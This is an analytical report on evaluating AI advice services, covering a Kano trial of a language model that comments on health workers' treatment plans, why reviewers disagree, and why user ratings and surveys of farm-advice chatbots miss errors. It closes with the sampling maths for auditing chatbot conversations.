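Abaluck (2025), in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, the trial's registry entry, gives the model as OpenAI's o1-mini, in a version from September 2024. (The abstract of *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) gives it as GPT-4.)

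### Why the ratings cover fewer visits

The study covered 660 visits, but only 491 were correctly blinded. Until 25 February, because of an error in the record system, doctors always saw the original plan first, as plan A. Doctors tended to be harsher on whichever plan they read first, so the error would have made the revised plans look better than they were. The researchers discarded the early ratings but kept those visits for comparisons that didn't depend on a doctor's opinion, such as those with laboratory results.

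Some survey data are also missing because of a server disruption in April and May, according to Abaluck's replication package (2025). The main ratings by treating doctors cover 450 patients.

### Four verdicts

| Judge | What they judged | Verdict on the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Their own work, in 642 visits | It helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic doctors | Written records of 59 selected patients | Plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points |
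| Treating doctors | Plans for 450 patients they had examined | Plans with an error fell by 0.9 points (interval: 4.0 lower to 2.2 higher) |
| Laboratory tests | Testing decisions for three conditions | Fewer negative malaria tests, more negative anaemia and urine tests, no better detection |

In response to the comments, the health workers changed the medicines in 54% of plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. They reported a model error in only 0.5% of visits, although 10 of the 18 who answered the question at the end of their time in the study said the model sometimes made errors.

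Treating doctors found an error in about 64% of the original plans. They judged the original and revised plans equally harmful for 51% of patients, and for the rest they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often. With the model's help, the share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share that left out needed care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But tests that doctors considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients, and the share of plans with a missing diagnosis stayed at 43%.

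The doctors also estimated how much healthy time a patient would lose under each plan compared with the doctor's own. The scale for adults ran from no loss to 23 years, the estimated loss from failing to give the right antibiotics for septic shock. The average loss was about 1,018 hours with the original plan and 147 hours less with the revised one, but the interval for that difference ran from 840 hours less to 545 more. A few very serious cases can dominate such an average. The share of plans in the most harmful category fell by about 1 percentage point, which is weak evidence that the model sometimes prevented a serious mistake.

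### The same 59 patients

The 16-point and 0.9-point results differ partly because they cover different patients. The researchers chose the 59 cases because the treating doctor had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. Two from a group of three academic doctors, all with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, then reviewed each case. The table compares the treating doctors' ratings of these 59 patients with the academic doctors' ratings, in percentage points, with approximate intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

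| Change with the model's help | Academic doctors | Treating doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Plan has any error | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) |
| Plan could cause short-term harm | −12.5 (−21.1 to −3.9) | −5.0 (−17.2 to 7.2) |
| Plan raises the risk of lasting harm | −8.4 (−13.5 to −3.3) | −6.5 (−14.3 to 1.3) |
| Plan judged the less harmful of the two | +25.4 (12.5 to 38.3) | −7.1 (−30.4 to 16.2) |

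The academic doctors saw clear improvements on all four measures and the treating doctors saw none, but this alone doesn't prove that the groups disagreed about the model's effect. Their estimates for any error differ by 12.2 points, with an interval of about −0.6 to 25.0 if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, which just includes zero. The difference is clear only on the last measure, at 32.5 points (5.8 to 59.2). Since both groups rated the same patients, the errors in their estimates may be related, which could make these intervals somewhat too wide or too narrow.

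The two groups disagreed about individual plans. For short-term harm, Cohen's kappa was 0.06 between the treating doctor and one academic reviewer and 0.03 between the treating doctor and the other, barely better than chance. Much of this disagreement comes from different thresholds for calling a plan harmful. Treating doctors thought about 90% of the original plans could cause short-term harm, compared with 50% for the academics. With rates that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.2 even if treating doctors had flagged every plan that the academics flagged. The treating doctors' rate is high partly because the study used cases that they had already rated harshly. Agreement was better on lasting harm (0.28 and 0.32) and on which plan was preferable (0.20 and 0.29).

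### High blood pressure

Abaluck and colleagues read through the cases and found that patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seemed to account for most of the disagreement. In their example, a health worker had planned to give naproxen, a painkiller, to a woman with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model recommended measuring her blood pressure again, treating it if it stayed high, and being careful with naproxen, which can raise it.

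An academic doctor who reads this record may think of the stroke the woman could have in ten years. The treating doctor may think mainly of her leg, or may have learned from talking to her that she is unlikely to take a tablet every day. Academic doctors have more training and may judge long-term risk better, while treating doctors have better information about the patient. The study can't show which matters more here, because nobody followed these patients to see whether their blood pressure came down.

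The ratings only weakly support the idea that treating doctors overlooked long-term risk. Their estimate of the model's benefit on lasting harm was 6.5 points, close to the academics' 8.4. The groups differed more on whether a plan contained any error and on which plan was less harmful overall. But these estimates are imprecise, and a doctor can recognize a future risk yet give it little weight when comparing two plans for a patient in pain.

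The researchers had also instructed the model to address high blood pressure only if there were signs of a severe heart condition, "as it is a low priority". So some of the comments that academic doctors seem to have valued most were ones the model was supposed to leave out. A clinic that wants to prevent strokes would write that instruction differently and might benefit more from the same model.

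The treating doctors could also be wrong about the immediate problem. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) noted in their preregistered analysis plan that treating doctors have the best information about the patient but may make medical errors. The academics found a serious error by the treating doctor in only 2 of the 59 cases, but the laboratory results were less favorable to the doctors.

### What the laboratory tests found

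The table shows how many patients each plan would have tested. "Normal" includes patients who had no relevant symptoms and so didn't need a laboratory test, but excludes patients whose results were missing.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an abnormal result | 15 of 575 | 15 of 354 | 49 of 449 |
| Abnormal cases tested: original plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
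| Abnormal cases tested: revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Abnormal cases tested: doctor's plan | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Normal cases tested: original plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Normal cases tested: revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Normal cases tested: doctor's plan | 129 | 11 | 16 |

Health workers ordered far more malaria tests than doctors did, and the model's comments reduced the excess slightly. The revised plans missed one malaria case that the original plans would have tested. The model had advised confirming a positive test before starting treatment, but the health worker misunderstood, removed the test and kept the medicine.

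The fall in needless malaria testing is less certain than it looks. The share of patients who had a needless test fell by 3.8 percentage points in the 660 visits, but by only 1.4 points in the later 491, and the smaller fall could be due to chance.

For anaemia, the revised plans added 27 tests. One was positive, 23 were normal and 3 had no result. Abaluck and colleagues take this as a sign of poor diagnostic accuracy, because 11% of all the adults they screened had anaemia. But the numbers are small, and a random 24 of those adults would include no more than one case about a quarter of the time. For urinary tract infection, the revised plans added 15 tests, again with one positive. At 50 cents a test, that is $7.50 to find one more infection, which could be worth paying.

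Ordering a test that comes back negative isn't always a mistake either, since doctors often test to rule something out. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the treating doctors' decisions as the standard, and again found that the model mostly added anaemia and urine tests that the doctor had not ordered. The model also slightly reduced the number of anaemia tests that the doctor had ordered but the health worker had not.

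Better testing matters mainly if it leads to better treatment. Under the health workers' plans, patients would have received the wrong treatment, or missed treatment they needed, in 7.4% of the combinations of patient and condition. With the model's help, this fell by 0.4 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. Most plans would treat only after a positive test, so an extra test that came back negative usually added expense but did not lead to unnecessary medicine.

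The doctors tested only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia and 3 of the 15 with a urinary tract infection. A health worker who matched the doctors' decisions exactly would have missed most of these cases too, so agreement with the treating doctor is an imperfect measure of good care.

### Which suggestions health workers followed

To find out why the plans improved so little, Abaluck and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, list every change the first model had suggested. GPT-5 then classified each suggestion by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's and whether the health worker had followed it.

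The first model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, even though its instructions were to give two or three short sentences of advice. Of the suggested changes, 53% would have moved the plan towards the doctor's, 35% away from it and 12% in no clear direction. Health workers followed 34% of the suggestions, and 58% of those moved the plan towards the doctor's.

On average, they were therefore barely better than chance at choosing suggestions, but their results differed by kind of advice. The table shows the share of each kind that health workers followed.

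| Kind of suggestion | Followed, if towards the doctor's plan | Followed, if away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Health workers had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones about medicines and advice, but almost none for suggestions about tests. This fits the laboratory results, which showed that the revised plans added tests mostly for patients who turned out not to need them. Health workers may also have seen little reason to reject a test, because an unnecessary test seems harmless compared with a wrong medicine.

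Choosing better which suggestions to follow would have helped, but only to a limited extent. Following every suggestion would have made, on average, two changes per patient that brought the plan closer to the doctor's and 1.3 that moved it further away. Health workers who could perfectly identify the helpful suggestions would have made two useful changes per patient instead of 0.7, and none in the wrong direction.

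### The model with the doctor's observations

The model could comment only on what the health worker had written down. If she had not asked about a symptom, it might have been unable to tell that her plan was wrong. To test this explanation, the researchers combined the doctor's record of each patient's symptoms and examination with the health worker's original diagnosis and plan. They gave the model this combined note with the same instructions as before.

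The model's suggestions about tests improved. Per patient, the number in line with the doctor's plan rose from 0.37 to 0.47, and the number that moved away from it fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Suggestions about medicines did not clearly change. Across all kinds of suggestion, the model still made more than one per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's.

Missing information in the health worker's notes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the problem. The test may understate how much the missing information matters, since doctors don't write down everything they notice either. But doctors also tend to record findings that support their own plans, which should have made it easier for the model to agree with them.

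### A model as the judge of another model

These figures depend on GPT-5's classifications. In slides from September 2025, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) gave an earlier, preliminary count of only 2.8 suggestions per patient, of which 49% moved towards the doctor's plan and 26% moved away from it. In both counts, helpful suggestions outnumbered unhelpful ones, but the exact shares are uncertain.

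Other studies give reasons for caution about such judges. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight language models' scores of medical answers with physicians' scores. On at least one of the five tasks, every model agreed with physicians less often than physicians agreed with each other. GPT-5's agreement with physicians was 87% on one set of difficult diagnostic cases, fairly close to the 92% between physicians, but only around 30% on another set.

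The two models in the Kano study also came from the same company. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a judge had about 1.4 times the odds of accepting an answer if a model from its own provider had written it. This bias matters less in Kano because GPT-5 compared suggestions with a doctor's plan instead of judging whether they were good. Favoritism would also have inflated the first model's results, which were unimpressive anyway.

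Abaluck and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to rate the harm in both versions of each plan. GPT-5 rated 96% of the original plans as able to cause short-term harm, while the treating doctors rated 52% that way. It rated 57% as raising the risk of lasting harm, compared with 9% in the doctors' ratings. Yet GPT-5's ratings showed almost as little benefit from the model's help as the treating doctors' ratings did. Judges can therefore agree about whether an advice system improves plans even when they disagree widely about how many plans are bad.

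### The dry season and plans nobody carried out

The study took place in the dry season, when Kano's malaria rate is low, and only 2.6% of patients in the malaria analysis tested positive. When so few patients have malaria, removing a test for it rarely does harm. In the rainy season, the same comments could lead health workers to miss more cases or help them find more, and these results can't show which.

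The health workers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans, so they may have taken less care than in a real consultation. No patient was asking them for an injection, and they had no income to gain from selling a medicine. Many patients were also outside their usual work. In 77% of visits, the health worker said she would normally refer the patient to a doctor. But Sautmann and colleagues describe these health workers as better trained than average, so the results may not carry over to less trained workers.

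In the World Bank version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support for frontline health workers is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries. That is reasonable for this model in these clinics, but the study is weak evidence against newer models. A current model might make fewer suggestions, choose tests better and follow its instructions, though no model can know about a symptom that nobody asked about. The researchers could easily check for these improvements by giving a current model the same 660 notes, but they would need new visits to find out whether health workers made better use of its comments.

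### What written records leave out

The Kano study would have looked like a clear success if it had included only the academic reviews. Other studies that rely on readers have also had favourable results. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, also from Nigeria, found that reviewers preferred health workers' written answers when ChatGPT had helped with them, but these reviewers judged the text without examining a patient.

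Readers can check whether a plan follows from the notes, but they can't easily notice that the notes leave out a symptom. A model working from the same notes has the same difficulty, so a revised plan can be more complete and better reasoned but still treat the wrong illness. The academic doctors in Kano were somewhat better able to catch this error because they also saw the treating doctor's notes and all the test results. Reviewers who see only the health worker's record, as in the Kenyan studies, are more likely to miss it.

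Records also leave out care that did take place. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* compared medical records with recordings or direct observation of visits. In one study it covers, records showed only 31% of the times doctors had advised patients to stop smoking and 29% of the times they had discussed alcohol, but 83% of blood pressure measurements. Fuller notes can therefore be mistaken for better care, which may have happened in Nairobi.

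Adding reviewers solves only part of the problem, because some questions have no agreed answer. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had reviewers re-examine the records of 50 patients who had died. The second review agreed fairly well with the first on whether medical care had harmed the patient (kappa 0.64), but much less on whether the harm was preventable (0.32). In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagreed on about 22.5% of cases, and differences in specialty or in the wording of the scoring rule explained little of the disagreement.

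*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) separates questions of fact, such as whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, from questions of judgement, such as whether the note is complete enough. Reviewers can settle a disagreement about fact by looking again, but on a question of judgement several views may be defensible, and averaging them hides the disagreement. Whether it is worth treating high blood pressure in a patient who came about her leg is a question of judgement, at least until someone measures what happens to such patients.

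Many clinics have too few records for any of these reviews. According to *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, nurses, midwives and informal practitioners in developing countries are less likely than doctors to keep records. The records that exist in these countries have poorly matched how practitioners treat actors trained to present a standard set of symptoms.

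## Why failures go unreported

The Kano researchers could compare judgments of the model's help because they had arranged for doctors and a laboratory to check the plans. Ordinary advice services seldom have either, so their developers learn about mistakes mainly from what users and staff choose to report.

FarmerChat collects feedback in a fairly typical way. In *Farmer.Chat*, Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024) describe a quick thumbs up or down, and a star rating with room for comments. The team uses these ratings to decide which content to improve, so farmers who never rate anything have little influence on those decisions.

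| Signal | What the developer receives | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A thumbs up or down soon after the reply | The farmer hasn't tried the advice yet |
| Complaints | Messages from users who noticed a mistake | Many users don't notice, or can't spare the time or data |
| Repeat use | Counts of users and messages | People who give up don't explain why |
| Staff reports | Problems that nurses or field agents pass on | Staff see few conversations and have other work |

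### From errors to reports

A developer hears about a wrong answer only if the user notices the error and then reports it:

reported rate = true error rate × chance the user notices × chance a user who notices reports it.

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, users notice 20% of the wrong ones, and they report 5% of those they notice. Out of 2,000 answers, 100 are wrong, users notice 20 of them, and the developer receives one report. A service with only one wrong answer in 2,000 would also receive one report if its users noticed and reported every error.

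These values are invented, and no published study appears to have measured all three for an advice service. The chance of noticing probably differs between groups of users, which can reverse their apparent order:

| Users | Answers that are wrong | Errors noticed | Noticed errors reported | Reports per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced farmers writing in English | 4% | 50% | 5% | 10 |
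| New farmers calling in Gikuyu | 12% | 5% | 5% | 3 |

The Gikuyu callers get three times as many wrong answers as the English speakers but send less than a third as many reports. A developer who relied on those reports would assign the agronomist to help the English speakers.

User reports can become less informative as a model improves. Suppose a new version halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, mostly by removing obvious mistakes, and the chance that a user notices an error falls from 20% to 4%. If users report 5% of the errors they notice, reports fall from one in 2,000 answers to one in 20,000. A developer who relies on those reports would see a tenfold improvement, although the error rate only halved.

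Users can also complain about correct answers. If they object to 0.1% of them, the 1,900 correct answers in the original example produce about two complaints, compared with one about a real error. Staff who read those complaints might reasonably conclude that most are mistaken and stop investigating.

### Users who can't judge the answer

The best evidence on whether people notice failures comes from health care, not chatbots. *Expectations of healthcare quality* (Roder-DeWan, Gage and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey in which 17,996 internet users in 12 low- and middle-income countries were given a description of a clinic visit. In it, a courteous nurse changes a man's blood pressure medicine without measuring his blood pressure or asking about his symptoms. Over half of respondents (53%) rated this care as good or better. The odds of doing so were 2.2 times as high for people with no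 formal schooling as for university graduates.

Lack of medical knowledge can't fully explain this, because about as many people (54%) approved of a version in which the problem was the nurse's rudeness, which anyone can judge. Some respondents may choose the favourable end of any scale, which would also explain why those who called their own health excellent were much more likely to approve.

*Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries* (Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues, 2026) found far less approval of poor care than the earlier survey did. It used nationally representative samples, mostly interviewed by telephone. Only 16% of 18,312 respondents rated a description of a plainly poor visit as fair or better, and under 8% rated it as good or better, which was the earlier survey's cut-off. The two surveys used different descriptions and countries, so the gap doesn't show that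 people have become better judges. National wealth didn't reliably predict the ratings. The share rating the visit as fair or better was 6% in the United Kingdom, 31% in India and 41% in South Korea.

In both surveys, people with less education were more likely to accept poor care, which would make a badly served group look safe. Both surveys described care with faults that an ordinary person could recognize. A wrong dose stated confidently by a chatbot is harder to recognize, so users may notice fewer of its errors than these surveys suggest.

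Information may help users recognize failures. *The nurse did not even greet me* (Hompashe, 2021) concluded that informed patients in South Africa were better equipped to assess how the health system treated them. But even trained professionals don't always report failures. The health workers in Kano reported a model error in 0.5% of visits, although 56% of those who answered a later question said the model sometimes made errors.

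### Late results, shared phones and separate records

Even a farmer who knows her crop well may be unable to tell whether advice caused a bad harvest. In the second season of the Odisha trial, 21% of farmers without the telephone service lost more than half their rice. If bad advice raised that risk to 25%, then of every 25 farmers who followed it and lost that much, 21 would have done so anyway. A farmer who blamed the weather would probably be right, and the developer would not hear about the four losses the advice caused.

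The person harmed by the advice may not be the one who asked for it. A woman may ask her question through her husband's phone, and a later request for a rating goes to him. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a telephone survey of FarmerChat users in Kenya, found that 79% had shared the app's advice in the previous 30 days. Those who shared it told a median of five men and four women, so most people who heard the advice had no conversation of their own to rate.

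If the result of a chatbot's advice is recorded, it is usually somewhere the developer won't see it. A nurse may treat a child whose mother followed bad advice, but she writes the visit in the clinic's register and has no reason to contact the developer. If a family eats most of the maize it grows, its harvest may not be recorded at all. Even in the Kenyan clinic trial, where the advice and the visit were in the same electronic record, researchers had to telephone patients to learn whether they had recovered.

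No study appears to have measured how much reporting falls because of each of these causes: delay, shared phones and separate records. They are inferred from how the services work, not from comparing services with and without them.

### The cost of a complaint

A complaint takes time and, on many services, mobile data. One 26-year-old woman told 60 Decibels that she had been promised free use of FarmerChat during training, but that it mostly needed data she didn't always have. CGAP's *Beyond the Chat* describes an arrangement with the Kenyan network Safaricom that made the app free to use. Safaricom customers sent nearly 1.2 times as many messages as users without free access and stayed engaged 1.3 times as long. Free access wasn't randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If the cost of data does discourage people from asking ordinary questions, it probably discourages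 complaints at least as much, because a complaint brings the sender no new advice.

People also need a reason to think that complaining will change something. *Health Workers' Behavior, Patient Reporting and Reputational Concerns* (Mbiti and Serra, 2018) describes an experiment with patients and health workers in Kenya. The health workers performed better when complaints had tangible consequences, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Patient Complaints on Health Provider Performance in Kenya*. This was a controlled exercise with 319 people, not a working complaints system. A chatbot's answers improve only if someone at the company changes them, and the user who complained may never see the change.

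Asking staff to report failures would take up their time. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers in India that could also send questions to nurse-midwives. The nurse-midwives accepted only 1,491 of 6,915 requests, about 22%. These were requests for help, not for error reports, but a reporting scheme would compete for the same time.

### People who stop using the service

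Dissatisfied users can leave a service, which raises the satisfaction rate among those who remain. Suppose 1,000 farmers try a service, of whom 600 get good advice and 400 get bad advice that they eventually recognize. A quarter of the first group and three-quarters of the second stop using it, leaving 450 farmers who got good advice and 100 who got bad advice. If the developer surveys the remaining users and all of them answer honestly, 82% will report good advice, compared with the 60% of the original 1,000 who received it.

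Departures could therefore be a warning, especially if people who ask in one language or about one crop leave much faster than others. But people also leave because the season ends, a phone breaks or their question has been answered. In this example, a third of those who left had received good advice. No published study of these services appears to have surveyed a random sample of former users about why they stopped, so it isn't known how often bad advice is the reason.

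Average usage can hide people who barely used a system. Over 107 days, the 20 community health workers in the ASHABot study sent an average of 88 messages each, but one sent 555, nearly a third of the total, and two sent none. The chatbot's records would contain plenty about the most active worker's problems but wouldn't show why two workers never messaged it.

### Answers that please the interviewer

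Developers can call users instead of waiting for complaints, but people may tell an interviewer what they think she wants to hear. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this in *Yours is Better!* (2012), using 450 short interviews with men in Bangalore. An interviewer played the same music video on two identical phones and said that one phone used "my new player". Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer that phone as the other. The figure rose to five times when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator. The drivers preferred her phone even when its video was obviously worse.

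The study used only one foreign and one local interviewer, so some of the difference may come from the interviewers themselves. The drivers also had nothing to lose by being polite about a video player. A farmer who has lost a crop might be franker, unless she thinks praise will keep a free service running. *Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities* (2021) describes this motive in rural surveys, where people may agree with a statement because they expect that doing so will benefit their community.

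Survey wording can also hide failures. In a Nigerian experiment that the World Bank describes, patients' reported satisfaction fell on 10 of 11 items when researchers reworded the survey's statements. Surveys of AI advice still ask people how far they agree with statements, despite this risk. *Pezego-HITL* (2026), which presents a farm advice app in Ghana, uses statements such as "I trust the farming recommendations generated by the app". It also asks farmers whether the recommendations saved most, some or none of their crops. A farmer whose crops did worse because of the app has no answer to choose, so the question can't detect harm.

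Even honest satisfaction ratings don't measure the quality of advice. The World Bank post notes that patients may dislike hard truths, and a farmer may well give a thumbs down to a correct reply that her crop can't be saved. In the Kenyan clinic trial, patients were equally satisfied with and without the tool, although physicians preferred the notes written with it.

### Two surveys of farm advice users

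The main satisfaction measure in farm advice is the net promoter score. Users rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the service. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

Collis and colleagues report a survey of over 800 farmers in which the AI advice systems in Kenya and Bihar scored an average of about 60. Comparable figures for digital farm services were 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya. Collis and colleagues call the result promising and say rigorous evaluations of yields and livelihoods should come next.

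For the FarmerChat survey, 60 Decibels drew a random sample from 7,131 Kenyan contacts who had used the service at least once since January 2025. This was a good choice because it could include people who had since stopped using the service. Interviewers completed 450 calls in July and August. FarmerChat scored 63 (67% minus 4%), and 90% of respondents reported no challenges with it.

But only 19% of the people in the sample responded. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a small trial of a clinical assistant for doctors, shows how much nonresponse can matter. Thirteen of its 16 respondents were enthusiastic and none was critical, for a score of 81. Another 13 doctors didn't answer. The score would fall to 45 if they were all lukewarm and to 0 if they were all critical. FarmerChat's overall score would be 12 if the 81% who didn't respond would have scored 0 on average. That is a harsh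 assumption, since many people miss calls for reasons unrelated to farming advice. But the survey's stated margin of error of about 4% covers only random sampling error, not differences between people who answered and people who didn't.

The respondents were also unusual farmers. Just over half had attended a university, polytechnic or similar institution, 72% were men, and 80% named text search as one of the most useful features. 60 Decibels concludes that FarmerChat isn't reaching the farmers with the lowest literacy.

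Women gave FarmerChat a score of 75 and men gave it 57. Women were also less likely to report a challenge (7% against 12%), yet they were less likely to find all of the information easy to understand (58% against 66%). People who had never used a similar service also reported fewer challenges, which 60 Decibels suggests may be because they had nothing to compare it with. Both patterns fit the reporting model's prediction for users who notice fewer errors. They would also be expected if women received better service, and many women had attended training sessions designed for them. Without an independent check of FarmerChat's answers, the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

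Several questions asked farmers to judge the effect of the advice for themselves. For example, 78% said their latest season was much better because of FarmerChat. To answer accurately, a farmer would need to know how the season would have gone without it. Nearly everyone (96%) said FarmerChat had improved their way of farming, and almost nobody said it had made their farming worse. A system that harmed some of its users could get similar answers if those users blamed the rain for their poor results.

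The survey also reports that 61% of respondents were "meaningful users", compared with 27% in an earlier Kenyan benchmark. This measure combines the farmer giving the service a recommendation rating of 9 or 10, saying it met all or most of their needs, and crediting it with a much better season. All three are opinions that politeness would raise together, and none of them measures how often the farmer used the service.

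### Users, messages and multiplied yields

An advantage of engagement figures is that they don't depend on users' memory or politeness. They show that people tried a service and, if they came back, that they probably found some use for it. FarmerChat's wide reach is an achievement, since Collis and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 5% of farmers in sub-Saharan Africa actively use any digital farm service.

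Counts of messages and answers are hard to interpret. CGAP reports that women sent FarmerChat an average of 11.41 messages and men 9.75. The women may have found it more useful, or they may have needed more attempts to get a clear answer. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* states that an Indian government chatbot has "resolved" over 8.2 million queries about benefit payments, but this figure doesn't show how many of those farmers then received their money.

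Some of the largest claims concern Virtual Agronomist, an iSDA tool that gives farmers fertiliser plans. Its users reported average yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of farmers without it, according to Collis and colleagues. The World Bank article credits the tool with yields 1.6 times higher and profit gains of up to 4.7 times, but describes no comparison group. Trials of simpler advice have found much smaller effects. Text message reminders raised Kenyan sugarcane yields by 8%, according to Singh and colleagues, and the Odisha telephone service raised rice yields by 1.7%.

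A before-and-after comparison can show a large gain even when the advice is useless. Suppose a farmer usually harvests 10 bags of maize but gets only 6 in a drought, and the loss persuades her to sign up for advice. If the rains return, she harvests 10 bags again, about 1.7 times as much as in the drought. Comparing her with farmers who didn't sign up would remove the effect of the rain, but not the effect of savings if farmers who can afford fertiliser are more likely to sign up.

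Gains of this size are possible. A farmer on exhausted soil who uses the right fertiliser for the first time may harvest far more, although much of the gain comes from the fertiliser itself, which her neighbour may be unable to buy. Profit multiples also look large when the starting profit is small, since going from 1,000 shillings to 4,700 is a 4.7-fold gain. "Up to" describes the best case, so typical gains may be smaller.

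### What surveys do well

60 Decibels finished its 450 FarmerChat interviews, each about 40 minutes long, within two months, while a trial that measures harvests needs at least a full season. Comparing FarmerChat's scores with those from the firm's other surveys also removes some of the bias from polite answers, if those surveys reached similar farmers and asked in the same way.

Surveys are good at finding problems that users can see. Respondents told 60 Decibels about photographs that got no reply, an app that was slow to start and English words they didn't know. In the 800-farmer survey, half of those who hadn't applied the advice said they couldn't get the inputs or lacked the money. Farmers can report all of these problems without knowing whether the advice was correct, and a developer can start fixing some of them the same week.

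An interviewer's call also makes it much easier to complain, but it doesn't help a farmer notice an error. When asked directly, only 8 of the 450 FarmerChat users mentioned inaccurate information. FarmerChat may be very accurate, or its mistakes may be hard to see.

Asking people what they did is more informative than asking whether they are happy. 60 Decibels reminded farmers what their last three questions to FarmerChat were about and asked what they had done as a result. The interviewers did not see FarmerChat's replies. Of all respondents, 96% remembered at least one question, 66% described an action or decision, and 49% described one that at least partly matched the reply.

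A match shows that a farmer followed the advice but doesn't show whether it helped. One farmer asked how many meals a day a dairy cow needs. The published reply recommended two or three balanced meals and suggested Napier grass. The farmer reported raising the cows' feed from 50 to 70 kilograms a day, adding young maize plants, and getting 22 litres of milk instead of 18. The published reply didn't recommend the larger ration or the maize, and the interview didn't record what the extra feed cost.

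## Checking conversations and records after release

A farmer may not notice that a reply gave her the wrong dose, but an agronomist who reads the same reply probably will. In an audit, qualified people review a planned sample of conversations or records. An audit doesn't depend on complaints, so it can cover users who never rate an answer.

### Drawing and grading the sample

A basic audit has four steps:

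1. List every conversation from a period, such as the past month, and draw some at random.
2. Draw extra conversations from small groups, such as speakers of one language, people in one region, callers on the voice line and new users.
3. Have local experts grade each answer for safety and for whether the user could carry out the advice.
4. Repeat the audit whenever the model, its instructions or its documents change.

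Staff who choose conversations themselves tend to pick memorable ones. A random sample of messages can also mislead, because a few people may send a large share of them. In the ASHABot study, a single health worker would supply nearly a third of such a sample. To learn how the typical user fares, a team can pick users at random and then pick one conversation at random from each.

"Is this advice practical?" is hard to grade consistently. Google Research recommends splitting broad questions like this into narrow ones for both human and automated graders. A grader could check whether shops in the district sell the product, whether the reply gives its full cost, and whether the model asked about the previous crop before recommending fertiliser. On a voice line, the grader should listen to the caller's recording, because the transcript may be wrong. If a farmer asks about mushrooms and the transcript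 says "mosquitoes", someone who reads only the transcript might approve a sensible answer about mosquitoes.

Graders should not know which model wrote an answer, especially if they work for the service. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) had independent Nigerian physicians grade the answers without knowing which model had produced them, because six of its authors work for HelpMum, the Nigerian organisation that built two of the models.

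### How many answers to read

If a share p of answers is unsafe, the chance that a random sample of n answers contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1.1% of answers are unsafe, this chance reaches 95% at n = 271. On average, such a sample contains three unsafe answers.

The same formula can be used to estimate an upper limit on the rate of unsafe answers when an audit finds none. The chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% when p is above roughly 3/n. If graders find nothing unsafe in 271 answers, the true rate is therefore probably below 3/271, or 1.1%, but it may not be zero.

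| Unsafe answers | Answers to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1.1% | 271 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Graders therefore have to read more answers to audit a better model. These numbers also assume that graders recognize every unsafe answer. If they recognize only 80% of them, they need to read 339 answers when 1.1% of answers are unsafe.

A group that makes up 5% of traffic accounts for only about 14 of the 271 answers. If 5% of that group's answers were unsafe, the team would have only about an even chance of seeing an unsafe answer among the 14. If all 14 were safe, the group's true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 19%. To learn as much about this group as about the whole service, the team has to read 271 answers from that group too.

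Sampling extra answers from a small group distorts the overall rate of unsafe answers unless each group's rate is weighted by its share of traffic. Suppose the main group accounts for 95% of traffic and the small group for 5%, and graders find 2 unsafe answers among 271 from the main group and 14 among 271 from the small one. Pooling them gives 16 out of 542, or 3.0%. Weighting them gives 0.95 × 0.74% + 0.05 × 5.17%, or about 1.0%, which is the right estimate for the service, though the small group's rate of 5.17% is the more useful finding.

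In the Rwandan study, a nurse's written answer cost $3.80. If grading an answer cost the same, grading 271 answers would cost about $1,030, and grading five groups of that size would cost about $5,150. A large service can afford this, but a small charity might manage it only once or twice a year.

### Checking again after each change

An audit that can find a problem may still be too small to show that the problem has grown. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 1.1% to 2.2%, graders would need to read about 2,100 answers from before the change and 2,100 from after it. Experts can instead compare both versions' answers to the same set of difficult questions. This takes less work but covers only the first reply, not the conversation that follows.

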